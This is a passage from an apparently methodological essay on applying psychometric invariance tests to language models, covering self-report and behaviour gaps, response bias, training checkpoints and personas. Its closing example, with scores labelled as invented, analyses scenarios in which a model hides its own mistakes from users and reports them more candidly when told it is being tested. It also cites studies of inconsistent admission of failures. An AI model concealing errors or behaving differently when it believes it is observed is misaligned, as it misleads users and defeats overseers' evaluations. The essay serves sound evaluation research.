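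Here $x_{mi}$ and $y_{mi}$ are the self-report and behaviour of model $m$ in row $i$, and $\bar{x}_m$ is the model's average self-report. The within-model effect $\beta_w$ measures how a model's behaviour differs when it reports more of something than it usually does. The between-model effect $\beta_b$ measures how average behaviour differs between models with different average self-reports. The table gives standardised effects for the grid in shared conversations. Positive values are in the direction that psychological theory predicts, which for intentions means that self-report and behaviour agree.

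| Self-report and task | Within models | Between models |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism, risk-taking | −0.05 | 0.63 |
| Openness, implicit bias | 0.01 | −0.96 |
| Intention, risk-taking | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Intention, implicit bias | −0.63 | −0.03 |

Models with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks, as theory predicts, but a model didn't take fewer risks in the rows where it reported more neuroticism. As with the three typists, the two effects can differ because models differ in their training, while within one model only the settings, the random draws and the questionnaire version change.

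The between-model effects are estimated from only eleven averages, and the confidence interval for neuroticism runs from 0.21 to 1.05. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compared more models and found that, across them, self-reports correlated only 0.09 on average with people's ratings of the models' behaviour. The main exception was verbosity, at 0.40.

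### The same behaviour scored twice

The strong negative effect for implicit bias within models probably comes from the scoring. In separate conversations, the task prompt names neither strategy, so each behaviour apparently counts twice, once for each version of the questionnaire. For example, a model that changes its answer to suit the user in 90% of the dilemmas scores 0.1 for judging independently and 0.9 for deferring. If it rated its intention to judge independently at 6 out of 7 and its intention to defer at 3, its self-report and behaviour correlate at −1 across the two rows, although both rows record the same behaviour.

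The published results fit this explanation. If a model's two scores always add up to 1, every model averages 0.5, so there is no difference between models to predict. In separate conversations, the between-model effects are 0.00 for risk-taking, sycophancy and implicit bias, with both the grid and the personas. For honesty, where the two strategies are not opposites, they are −0.07 and −0.09.

The correlation of −0.66 for implicit bias therefore mainly reflects a real gap between the models' self-reports, which predict unbiased sorting, and their actual sorting, which is stereotyped. It doesn't show that a stronger intention to avoid bias goes with more bias, although Kocielnik and colleagues interpret it that way and compare the models to people whose efforts to suppress a bias backfire.

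Their own check supports the simpler explanation. Using the unconverted behaviour, they subtracted each setting's results under one questionnaire version from its results under the other, then correlated the differences. The correlation was 0.16 for implicit bias, −0.02 for sycophancy and 0.46 for risk-taking. Risk-taking was also the only task where self-reports and behaviour rose together within a single version. On the other three tasks, the rows formed two clusters, one for each version.

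The intention to judge independently and the intention to defer are two different items, so putting them in separate rows makes a difference between items look like a difference between respondents. For three of the four tasks, one model's 54 rows may therefore contain little more information than a single comparison between two strategies.

### A theory of AI assistants in general

Even when a model's self-reports and behaviour agree across separate conversations, they may share a cause that isn't specific to that model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine behavioural evaluations on models that included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Each row of their data was a situation, such as a school or university subject in which a model might abandon a correct answer under pressure. They asked each model to predict how often it would show a given behaviour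 in each situation, then correlated the predictions with its actual behaviour.

The correlation averaged 0.04 when the models saw only a description of the situation and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. It was higher, at 0.28, when they answered the same question about capable AI agents in general, and highest, at 0.35, for the average of other models' predictions about themselves. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models also predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

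Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned a shared picture of AI assistants from their training text. This picture is the same under every seed, so it couldn't make one model's self-reports and behaviour vary together across the sampling grid. But it could determine which of two strategies a model endorses, and the correlations in separate conversations seem to depend mostly on that endorsement.

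### What personas changed

The comparison between the grid and the personas is easier to interpret for the Big Five, where each setting or persona has only one questionnaire. In the table below, spread is the average standard deviation of a model's scores, and stability is the correlation between its scores in two separate runs with the same settings or persona. Each cell lists the grid figure first and the persona figure second.

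| Trait | Cronbach's alpha | Spread | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.67, 0.80 | 0.21, 0.36 | 0.01, 0.61 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.69, 0.82 | 0.14, 0.17 | 0.03, 0.06 |
| Extraversion | 0.24, 0.86 | 0.15, 0.19 | 0.02, 0.33 |
| Agreeableness | 0.61, 0.79 | 0.13, 0.16 | 0.07, 0.17 |
| Neuroticism | 0.72, 0.83 | 0.17, 0.18 | 0.10, 0.14 |

The grid alphas are averages over all eleven models, including GPT-4o mini, which gave nearly the same answers in every row. Without it, the grid alpha for extraversion is 0.63. Personas clearly widened the spread only for openness and, slightly, for agreeableness. The planned behaviour scores varied a little more with personas, but not significantly. Their stability rose from 0.33–0.62 to 0.51–0.76, depending on the construct.

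The most revealing case is Openness under the grid, where the items agreed fairly well within each completed questionnaire but a second run with the same settings gave an unrelated score. The model answered all 44 items in one response, so its later answers may have followed an early answer given by chance. With personas, much of the variation in scores recurred in the second run, presumably because the prompt contained the same description.

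The two tests also differed in temperature. Kocielnik and colleagues ran all the personas at 0.2, while the grid included 0.5 and 0.9, so some of the added stability may come from the lower temperature. The comparison would have been fairer with the same temperatures for both.

Greater stability did not make behaviour match the self-reports. For honesty in separate conversations, personas lowered the average correlation from 0.53 to 0.38, mostly because the correlation fell in the few models where it had been high. For sycophancy, the average correlation rose by 0.16, but the confidence interval from resampling the models includes zero. If these correlations mostly reflect the gap between the two questionnaire versions, adding variety among the personas could hardly have changed them. The Big Five results avoid that problem, and their correlations with behaviour in separate conversations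 also stayed near zero.

Most of these personas describe jobs and interests, and a television set designer has no obvious reason to defer to a user more than a potter does. Personas that describe the relevant trait would be a stronger test. In an earlier study by the same group, *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told models to be agreeable. The models' agreeableness scores rose sharply, with a regression coefficient of 3.95, but the coefficient for sycophancy was only 0.03 and not significant.

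Personas may have strengthened the link with behaviour in one case. In shared conversations, the correlation between openness and risk-taking rose from 0.06 with the grid to 0.21 with personas. This increase was significant in a pooled regression but not in the main test. Openness also had the largest increase in spread, which alone could have raised the correlation.

### What follows for invariance

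One model and one questionnaire can therefore give quite different results depending on whether the rows of data come from the grid of sampling settings or from personas. A factor analysis of openness would mostly describe variation that disappears on a second run if it used the grid, but variation that largely returns if it used personas.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found that how researchers collect answers also matters. Across 24 models, allowing neutral answers and abstentions when models stated their values improved the match between those values and the models' later forced choices. Allowing abstention in the choices as well reduced the correlation to about zero or below.

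These differences do not prove that metric or scalar invariance fails between the grid and the personas. As in the simulated survey samples, alpha can rise while every unstandardised loading stays the same. A correlation with behaviour can change too, and neither statistic measures intercepts.

A direct test would treat the grid and the personas as two groups and compare the loadings and intercepts of the 44 Big Five items. The study has only 27 settings and 30 personas per model, which is too few rows to do this for one model. Pooling the eleven models gives 297 and 330 rows but mixes differences between models with differences within them. Subtracting each model's average from its answers would remove the differences between models, but the analysis would still have to assume that all eleven models have the same loadings.

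## Other models and earlier versions as respondents: studies of 56 and 244 models

Researchers can also use each model as one respondent, with one row of data. This is the closest parallel to testing a sample of people, because the respondents have different weights and may differ in the trait itself, rather than being one model playing different characters. The rows can be models from many developers, versions from one developer, or checkpoints from a single training run. In every case, the model of interest supplies only one row, and the loadings describe how models differ.

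### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 instruction-trained models, 46 of them open and 10 proprietary. Each item had its own call at temperature zero, so every model gave one fixed answer per item. The researchers compared these answers with those of 20,993 people to find out whether models differ in personality or mainly in response bias. They describe an answer as

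$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait level, $b_i$ is its response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for forward-keyed items, where agreement indicates more of the trait, and −1 for reverse-keyed items. Over many items the noise averages out, so a respondent's average answers to the forward-keyed items ($F_i$) and reverse-keyed items ($R_i$) are

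$$F_i = \theta_i + b_i, \qquad R_i = 2m - \theta_i + b_i.$$

Suppose a model averages 4.0 on the forward-keyed neuroticism items and 3.6 on the reverse-keyed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the difference between the averages is 0.2, which puts its trait level at 3.2, close to the midpoint of 3. Half their sum is 3.8, which is 0.8 above the midpoint, so the model's answers mostly reflect a bias toward agreeing with items whatever they say.

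The constant $2m$ doesn't affect the covariance of the two averages across respondents, which is therefore

$$\mathrm{Cov}(F,R) = \mathrm{Cov}(\theta + b,\; b - \theta) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2.$$

The two terms that involve both trait and bias cancel. The covariance is negative if respondents differ mostly in the trait, because those who score high on forward-keyed items then score low on reverse-keyed ones. It is positive if they differ mostly in bias, because the two averages then rise together. The table gives the correlations between the two averages.

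| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | +0.73 | +0.64 | +0.81 | +0.61 | +0.68 |
| People | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.82 |

If trait and bias are also uncorrelated, a correlation of $\rho$ means that bias accounts for $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variance between respondents. That share is 81–90% in the models and 9–16% in people.

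Five models gave the same number for all 300 items, but the correlations stay between +0.55 and +0.74 without them. Even if the models overlapped so much that the 56 were equivalent to only 20 independent ones, the lowest correlation, for agreeableness, would still be above zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.23 to 0.83.

A high share of bias can mean that bias varies a lot or that the trait hardly varies. Both seem to be true here, since the models clustered near the midpoint on every trait but differed widely in bias. Some favoured the high end of the scale and others the low end, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the pattern. Larger open models were slightly less biased, but the difference wasn't significant. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones on average, but their correlations were still positive.

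### How bias imitates a common factor

Once the reverse-keyed items are reversed as usual, the score on item $j$ is $\theta_i + k_j b_i$ plus noise. The covariance of two items is $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$ if they are keyed in the same direction and $\sigma_\theta^2 - \sigma_b^2$ if they are keyed in opposite directions.

In a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items, every pair of items therefore has the same positive covariance, and a single factor fits perfectly even if the models don't differ in the trait. An analyst who compared two groups of models would find this factor in both and accept configural invariance. The later steps wouldn't expose the mistake, because a bias that affects all the items equally can't be distinguished from the trait.

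Reverse-keyed items reveal the problem, though not necessarily through the fit indices. If models differ only in bias, one factor still fits a balanced questionnaire, but the reverse-keyed items load negatively when they should load positively. Reliability shows the problem more clearly. If a four-item test measures only bias, and items with the same keying correlate at 0.6, Cronbach's alpha is 0.86 when all four items are forward-keyed and −2.0 when two are reverse-keyed.

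Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across 29 instruments, including risk questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. A lottery task is balanced if the risky option is sometimes A and sometimes B. In the models, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated −0.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −0.41 in people. Instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items had alphas from 0.85 to 0.96, while balanced ones had alphas around or below zero.

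Models often misread negations, and reverse-keyed items often contain them, so a misunderstanding could be mistaken for bias. But dropping the negated items changed the personality correlations by at most 0.08. The items may also not suit language models, which is harder to rule out. If "I like to go to parties" has nothing to do with any disposition of a model, only bias can make the answers vary. Meyer and colleagues accept this possibility and don't conclude that models lack stable dispositions.

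### 244 models with almost no differences

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) first assessed five Big Five inventories for content validity, or whether the items suitably describe the trait in a language model. Versions adapted for language models were adequate, but the original human items were not. The researchers then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families.

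Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. If the remaining 97% were independent noise, a researcher would have to average about 75 scores per model to distinguish the models with a reliability of 0.70. Four of the five factors also correlated with one another at 0.92 or higher, too strongly to be treated as separate factors. The human factor structure therefore failed at the configural level again, although the items now suited the respondents better.

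Bias cancels out in the total score of a balanced questionnaire, so the 3% is consistent with the large differences in bias among the 56 models. For example, two models with a trait level of 3 and biases of −0.8 and +0.8 both score 3 on such a questionnaire, but they score 2.2 and 3.8 on its forward-keyed items alone.

Training is one likely reason the factors merged. Zierahn and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher on socially desirable traits than base models, which have only learned to predict text. If some models have had more of this training than others, the desirable traits will all correlate across models. Mixing base and instruction-tuned versions in one sample has a similar effect. Suppose two traits are uncorrelated within each kind of model, but instruction tuning raises both by two standard deviations. In a sample with equal numbers of both kinds, the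 traits correlate at 0.5. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* also found a broad "good assistant" factor, which drew on 11 of the 12 dimensions the instrument's items were written to cover.

Other comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models also find that instruction tuning changes the answers, but it doesn't always make them more positive. In six pairs of open models, Han and colleagues found higher openness and agreeableness and lower neuroticism after instruction tuning. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) used a questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored close to people on most scales, while the instruction-tuned version rated the world as less good, less safe and less alive. This comparison covers only one pair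 of models, no matter how many times each answered the questionnaire.

### How many independent respondents?

The 244 models are not independent draws. Many open models start from the same base weights, and developers train on much of the same text. They also use distillation, training a model on another model's output. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, show how distillation can pass on an attitude. They trained small Llama and Qwen models on WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots. The models became much more neutral on topics such as immigration, probably because GPT-3.5 had often been neutral in those conversations. A Llama and a Qwen model could therefore resemble each other because both were trained on a third model's output.

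Related models also tend to score similarly on questionnaires. *MindShift* (2025) plotted models by their scores on the MMPI-2, a clinical personality inventory, and found that they clustered by family and by whether they had instruction tuning. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found in their first audit that averaging several models' simulated survey answers did not add diversity.

The effective number of respondents is the number of independent models that would give equally precise results. If $n$ models come in equal families of $m$, and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation within families, the effective number for estimating an average is

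$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For a correlation between two items, roughly $\rho^2$ takes the place of $\rho$, so the loss is smaller. With 244 models in 49 families, or about five per family, the formulas give:

| Intraclass correlation within families | Effective number for averages | Effective number for correlations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 136 | 210 |
| 0.5 | 82 | 122 |
| 0.8 | 58 | 69 |
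| 1.0 | 49 | 49 |

The true numbers are probably lower, because the formulas assume that the families are independent. The formulas also can't account for anything that all the models share. If every developer trains its chatbot to be polite, politeness barely varies, and adding more chatbots won't show how the politeness items work.

Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) scored 183 open models from 11 developers in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*. Depending on the score, the intraclass correlation was between 0.09 and 0.13 within developers and between 0.16 and 0.22 within model series. If each developer had contributed the same number of models, the correlations within developers would make the 183 models worth about 60 to 76 independent ones for estimating an average.

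It may be more useful to leave out one developer at a time and check whether the factor structure holds. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* did this with 17 developers. Whichever developer was left out, at least 90% of the items stayed on their original factor. But the verbosity factor changed a lot without OpenAI's four models, with a congruence of only 0.61, so it apparently depended largely on one company's models.

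Another approach is to compare each model with itself, which avoids treating the models as a random sample. Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested eight models and mainly reported how each one changed when they changed the prompt. These comparisons cancel out whatever a model shares with related models, as long as the prompt doesn't affect those shared traits. They also cancel out the differences between models that a factor analysis needs.

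### An invariance test across training stages

Plisiecki and colleagues ran what seems to be the closest equivalent of a conventional invariance test, with models as the rows and training stage as the grouping variable. Their questionnaire has 48 items, chosen based on patterns in earlier models' answers. Half form what I will call the distress scale, covering anxiety, loss of control, faults and dubious ambitions, all of which assistants usually learn to deny. The other half form a warmth scale, covering happiness, affection, imagination and a sense of meaning.

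The sample included 82 base models, 101 finished assistants and 23 checkpoints from between these stages. The researchers combined items on similar subjects into small groups and fitted a two-factor model to models from before and after post-training, the instruction tuning and other training that turn a base model into an assistant. Requiring equal loadings raised chi-square by 37 for 12 constraints, so metric invariance failed. The average standardised loading on the distress scale was 0.61 in base models and 0.70 in post-trained ones. On the warmth scale, the averages were 0.65 and 0.64.

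The factor model fitted poorly even before this step, with a CFI of 0.83 in base models and 0.89 in post-trained ones. In a separate factor analysis of the base models, the two scales merged into one factor. By the usual standards, then, invariance fails at the configural level. The difference in the distress loadings is also hard to interpret, because base models gave much noisier answers, and noise alone lowers standardised loadings.

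Post-training raised warmth scores in 62 of 67 pairs of base and post-trained models, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Plisiecki and colleagues argue that this comparison is sound because the warmth loadings are nearly equal. But the comparison also requires equal intercepts, and these might well differ because the researchers had to force base models to answer with a number from the scale, whereas most post-trained models answered in their usual chat format.

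Response bias alone is unlikely to explain the rise in warmth. Each scale has 20 forward-keyed and 4 reverse-keyed items, so a uniform bias of $b$ raises both scores by $(20-4)/24$, or two thirds, of $b$. A bias of 0.30 would produce the whole rise, but it would also raise distress by 0.20, and distress rose by only 0.04. Bias could explain more of the rise only if post-training had also made the models deny distress. The average warmth score rose at all 11 developers. If rises and falls were equally likely, the probability of all 11 moving in the same direction would be about 0.001. This test treats each developer as one respondent, so it doesn't depend on how closely a developer's models resemble each other.

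### Checkpoints from one training run

Some developers publish checkpoints from each stage of post-training. The table shows the scores Plisiecki and colleagues report for two models from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Stage | OLMo 2 13B: distress | OLMo 2 13B: warmth | Olmo 3 32B Think: distress | Olmo 3 32B Think: warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
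| Preference optimisation (learning which answers people prefer) | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning (reward for correct answers) | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

Across the four checkpoints, distress and warmth correlate at 0.99 in the first model and −0.57 in the second. Four rows are very weak evidence, and the base models answered in a different format, but the example shows how two training runs could produce opposite correlations. Pooling the runs in one table would hide this difference, as in the example of the three typists.

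Bhatia and colleagues followed training more closely, saving checkpoints every 100 or 500 steps and asking each one 550 questions on 11 topics, five times each. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral. Training a small Llama 3 model on WildChat raised its probability of being neutral on immigration by 0.38, and that probability was close to its peak after only 9% of the fine-tuning. Training on Alpaca, a dataset of mostly practical tasks, raised neutrality by 0.01 and support by 0.15. Preference optimisation on a standard dataset changed the answers much less.

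These results show when the answers changed, but the study did not test invariance. A more neutral answer might mean that the model's values changed or that it learned to answer any contentious question cautiously. Such caution would shift the intercepts of all the contentious items, and even a scalar test might miss that shift.

The earliest checkpoints may be impossible to test. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for an internal direction that makes a small OLMo 3 model's answers more "evil". After 4.2 billion tokens of training, the answers were incoherent, and after 8.4 billion they were coherent but lacked the requested character. The search first succeeded at 12.6 billion tokens.

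A dense series of checkpoints also contains fewer independent respondents than checkpoints. If each checkpoint's score correlates at $r$ with the next, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, $n$ checkpoints estimate an average about as precisely as $n(1-r)/(1+r)$ independent ones. With 94 checkpoints and a correlation of 0.9, that is about 5. Training also changes many things in the same direction. If politeness and arithmetic both improve steadily, they correlate almost perfectly across checkpoints, just as shoe size and vocabulary do in a growing child. A factor analysis would then find a factor that mostly reflects how far training has progressed.

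### Respondent in one analysis, group in another

Psychologists can test the same people at several ages to check whether a questionnaire works the same way at 12 and at 20. In their data, the people are the rows and the ages are the groups. The stages of a single training run correspond to the ages, but the run is equivalent to only one person. To copy the human design, researchers need many training runs measured at the same stages, as in the comparison of base and post-trained models.

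Checkpoints have a clear advantage over people because a developer can return to one and train it again on different data, as Bhatia and colleagues did. Finished models also seem to change little between tests. When Plisiecki and colleagues retested 41 models after eight months, scores on both scales correlated at 0.93 with the earlier scores. Answers to the same item correlated at 0.56 over the eight months and 0.53 within a single run, so the delay added almost no variation beyond ordinary sampling noise.

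Whether a checkpoint is a respondent or a group depends on how many rows it supplies.

| Question | Rows | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Do the items work the same way before and after post-training? | Models | Training stages |
| Do a new release and the old one simulate people in the same way? | Personas | Releases |
| Which answers change together during one training run? | Checkpoints | None |
| Do they change together in the same way in two runs? | Checkpoints | Training runs |

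The survey audit of successive releases used the second design. The same checkpoint could appear in all four designs, but a loading would mean something different in each. For example, a loading describes differences between models in the first design and development within one model in the third.

### From many models to one

As with people, a factor found across models need not correspond to anything that produces one model's answers. Differences in training date alone can create such a factor. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) scored models on traits derived from their behaviour as agents and found that newer models were more planful (correlation with release date 0.42) but less responsible (−0.68). Two behaviours that both changed as training practices changed would therefore covary across models, even if changing one in a particular model had no effect on the other.

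Structure found across models can still serve as a calibrated reference for one model. After estimating the loadings and intercepts from other models, a researcher can place a new model on the same scale with a single row of data. The simplest such reference is a table of norms. In Plisiecki and colleagues' norms, a warmth score of 0.56 is at the 10th percentile among post-trained models but close to the 90th among base models. The score means little without a reference group, and the choice of group can reverse its interpretation.

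Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, extended this approach to tests of ability. They estimated the difficulty and slope of each benchmark question from the results of 102 models, leaving out the models they planned to test and their close relatives. With these values fixed, they estimated only the ability of each new checkpoint, choosing questions that suited its level. They followed six training runs, with 61 to 94 checkpoints each.

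This method gives developers a substantially better way to follow a training run. With ten questions per benchmark, its predictions of a checkpoint's rank on a related benchmark were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 places for predictions based on accuracy on ten random questions. It also showed that one model, OLMo2-7B, was still improving in the last 30% of its training, when its accuracy on a test of common sense had levelled off.

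The method assumes scalar invariance, meaning that each question has the same difficulty and slope for the checkpoint as for the 102 reference models. A researcher can partly check this by comparing the checkpoint's answers with what its estimated ability predicts. Suppose the checkpoint should solve three groups of similar questions 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, but solves them 30%, 50% and 98% of the time. The last group may have leaked into its training data. For an honesty test, the same check could show that a new version had learned to handle one familiar type of question without becoming more honest elsewhere. The check couldn't detect a shift shared by all the questions.

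References of this kind also go out of date. Hofmann and colleagues point out that all questions that no reference model could answer get roughly the same maximum difficulty, so a much stronger model soon reaches questions that the scale doesn't separate by difficulty. They recommend updating the reference regularly with results from newer models.

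## One test battery analysed with four different populations

The studies described so far used different models and questionnaires as well as different rows, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of rows matters by itself. This section's example keeps the test the same and changes only the rows. All scores for the six scenarios below are invented. Experiments on real models, described later, show how large such effects tend to be.

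### Six mistakes and two framings

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model reports its own mistakes. In each of six scenarios, the model makes an error during an office task and the user hasn't noticed. The model's final message scores 0 if it conceals the error, 50 if it mentions it vaguely and 100 if it reports it fully. Each scenario runs in a separate call. The latent trait is candour, and the two groups are framings of the prompt, which describes the situation either as a test or as ordinary work.

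The developer writes 100 personas, half of them candid and half guarded, and 100 wordings of the prompt, half of which ask directly about problems. The developer tests every persona with every wording under both framings, many times each. The table gives the average scores.

| Mistake | Ordinary work | Test | Rise | Persona loading | Wording loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Deletes a customer's file | 50 | 60 | 10 | 20 | 6 |
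| 2. Sends a payment twice | 54 | 64 | 10 | 20 | 6 |
| 3. Overwrites a colleague's edits | 60 | 68 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 4. Skips a required check | 56 | 64 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 5. Miscounts the rows in a summary | 62 | 68 | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| 6. Misstates a date in a draft | 66 | 72 | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| Average | 58 | 66 | 8 | | |

Under either framing, the expected score on scenario $j$ is

$$\mu_j + \lambda_j a + \kappa_j b$$

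where $\mu_j$ is the average for that framing, $a$ is +1 for a candid persona and −1 for a guarded one, and $b$ is +1 for a direct wording and −1 for an indirect one. Candid personas therefore average 70 on the first scenario in ordinary work, and guarded ones average 30. Personas matter most for serious mistakes, which a guarded character would rather hide. Wordings matter most for small ones, which the model may not think worth mentioning unless the prompt asks. Without a persona and with a standard wording, the model scores the averages in the table.

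### Where the covariance comes from

The law of total covariance splits the covariance between two scenarios into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, x_k) = E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, x_k \mid Z)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(E[x_j \mid Z],\, E[x_k \mid Z]\big)$$

Here $Z$ is the condition that produced a row, such as its persona. The first part is the average covariance within a condition, and the second is the covariance of the condition means. When $Z$ specifies the whole prompt and each scenario has its own call, the first part is zero, because separate calls with a fixed prompt are independent. All the covariance then comes from differences between the condition means.

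The next table applies the law to scenarios 1 and 2, and gives the total for scenarios 5 and 6 in the last column.

| Rows | Condition | Within conditions | Between condition means | Total | Total, scenarios 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples, one framing | The single prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeated samples, both framings pooled | Framing | 0 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 25 | 9 |
| Personas, one wording | Persona | 0 | 20 × 20 = 400 | 400 | 144 |
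| Wordings, one persona | Wording | 0 | 6 × 6 = 36 | 36 | 100 |
| Every persona with every wording | Persona | 36 | 400 | 436 | 244 |

Repeated samples all come from one condition, so there are no differences between condition means and no common factor. Pooling the two framings would produce a factor, but it would just be the framing effect, so the developer couldn't use it to test whether the scenarios work the same way under both framings. On scenarios 1 and 2, each framing's average is 5 points from the scenario's overall average, which gives a covariance of 25. A single factor with loadings of 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3 fits the covariances perfectly.

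Mixing personas and wordings in one table adds the two sources of variation together, so the table has two factors. The first scenario's loading is 20.9 when estimated from scenarios 1, 2 and 3, and 20.1 when estimated from scenarios 1, 3 and 5. With a single factor the two estimates would agree, but the second factor is easy to miss because a gap this small would look like noise in a real sample.

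### Personas pass the scalar step and wordings fail it

The developer can now test invariance twice with the same data. In the first analysis, each row is a persona and its scores are averages over all the wordings. In the second, each row is a wording and its scores are averages over all the personas. Both use the same answers, so the average for each scenario under each framing is identical in the two analyses, and only the loadings differ.

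Configural and metric invariance hold in both analyses because one factor fits each table and its loadings are the same in ordinary work and in a test. Scalar invariance also requires a single change in the trait to explain all six rises, with each rise proportional to its scenario's loading.

| Scenarios | Observed rise | Persona loading × 0.5 | Wording loading × 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
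| 3 and 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 and 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 |

With personas as the rows, a trait increase of 0.5 explains every rise exactly, so scalar invariance holds. It fails with wordings as the rows, because no single trait increase explains all the rises. An increase of 1 predicts too small a rise for the serious mistakes and too large a rise for the small ones, and any other value also leaves errors. The developer would therefore report item bias of about 4 points in four of the six scenarios.

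Both analyses are correct. Calling the situation a test changes the answers in the same proportions as giving the model a more candid persona, as the first analysis shows, but not in the same proportions as asking about problems more directly, as the second shows. If the test framing had raised the scores by 6, 8 and 10 points instead, the analysis using wordings as rows would have supported scalar invariance and the one using personas would not have. We can't say whether this battery "has scalar invariance across framings" until the developer specifies what the rows are.

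### Checkpoints from repeated training runs

For the fourth analysis, suppose the developer repeats the model's training many times and gives the battery to the final checkpoint of each run. These checkpoints would probably differ in candour. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model 20 times to solve arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models all solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but they admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failed attempts. Even ten continuations from the same state, saved halfway through training, ended with admission rates from 11% to 88% in the most extreme of eight such experiments.

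Suppose the loadings across checkpoints are 15, 15, 12, 12, 9 and 9 in ordinary work. Some runs have also taught the model to report small mistakes whenever the prompt mentions a test. The checkpoints therefore differ less on scenarios 5 and 6 under that framing, and those two loadings fall to 3. The covariance between scenarios 5 and 6 is then 81 in ordinary work and 9 in a test, while the covariance between scenarios 1 and 2 is 225 in both. One factor still fits each framing, but metric invariance fails. If the test framing had reduced all six loadings by a third, metric invariance would have held, because a smaller spread of candour among the checkpoints would have accounted for the change.

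The factor in such data might reflect a formatting habit rather than candour. Feng and colleagues found that admitting a failure takes several steps, such as checking the answer, starting a report and completing the admission. In their main experiment, inserting the paragraph break that normally came before a report made admissions more frequent. Adding a message that the answer was wrong did not make reporting any more consistent across runs. A formatting habit apparently explained part of the variation between runs. If all six scenarios ended in the same kind of report, that habit would affect every score and could produce a convincing factor.

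The table summarises the four analyses of the constructed battery. The last column gives the extra assumption each analysis needs to support a conclusion about the model's own candour.

| Rows | Common factor | Configural | Metric | Scalar | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples | None | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | The framing can't change the model's candour |
| Personas | Candour of the character played | Testable, holds | Testable, holds | Testable, holds | The scenarios relate to the model's candour as they do to its characters' |
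| Wordings | Directness of the request | Testable, holds | Testable, holds | Testable, fails | Direct requests act by making the model more candid |
| Checkpoints | Whatever training changed in all six scenarios | Testable, holds | Testable, fails | Not reached | The loadings across training runs also apply within this model |

### The same weights in both framings

The assumption in the first row has no counterpart in most human research, because a researcher can't make the same person Korean for the first half of a study and Canadian for the second. A developer can test exactly the same weights under both framings, with no memory carried over from one to the other.

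Psychological experiments come closer to this than comparisons of nationalities do. Wicherts, Dolan and Hessen (2005), in *Stereotype Threat and Group Differences in Test Performance*, point out that the groups in Mellenbergh's definition of invariance can be experimental conditions. They studied stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse on a test when reminded of a negative stereotype about their group. In one experiment, Dutch students from ethnic minorities and the majority took a test described as a measure of interests and abilities, and some were told that it was also an intelligence test. Wicherts and colleagues regard stereotype threat as measurement bias by definition, because it lowers scores without lowering ability. Later work has questioned how robust stereotype threat is, but the argument about measurement doesn't depend on that.

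If the model's weights fix its candour, the same reasoning applies to the battery. The weights were identical under both framings, so candour was too, and the rises of 10, 8 and 6 points are all non-invariance. This contradicts the persona analysis, which found scalar invariance because the shift was exactly proportional to the loadings and the scalar step missed it. On this view, the developer needs only repeated samples, not loadings, because any systematic difference between the two framings shows that the test works differently under each.

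It makes sense to think of candour this way because a developer choosing between two releases wants to know about each release, not about a prompt. If a release's candour score changes with the prompt, we would blame the test, just as we blame a bathroom scale that shows a different weight on carpet than on tiles.

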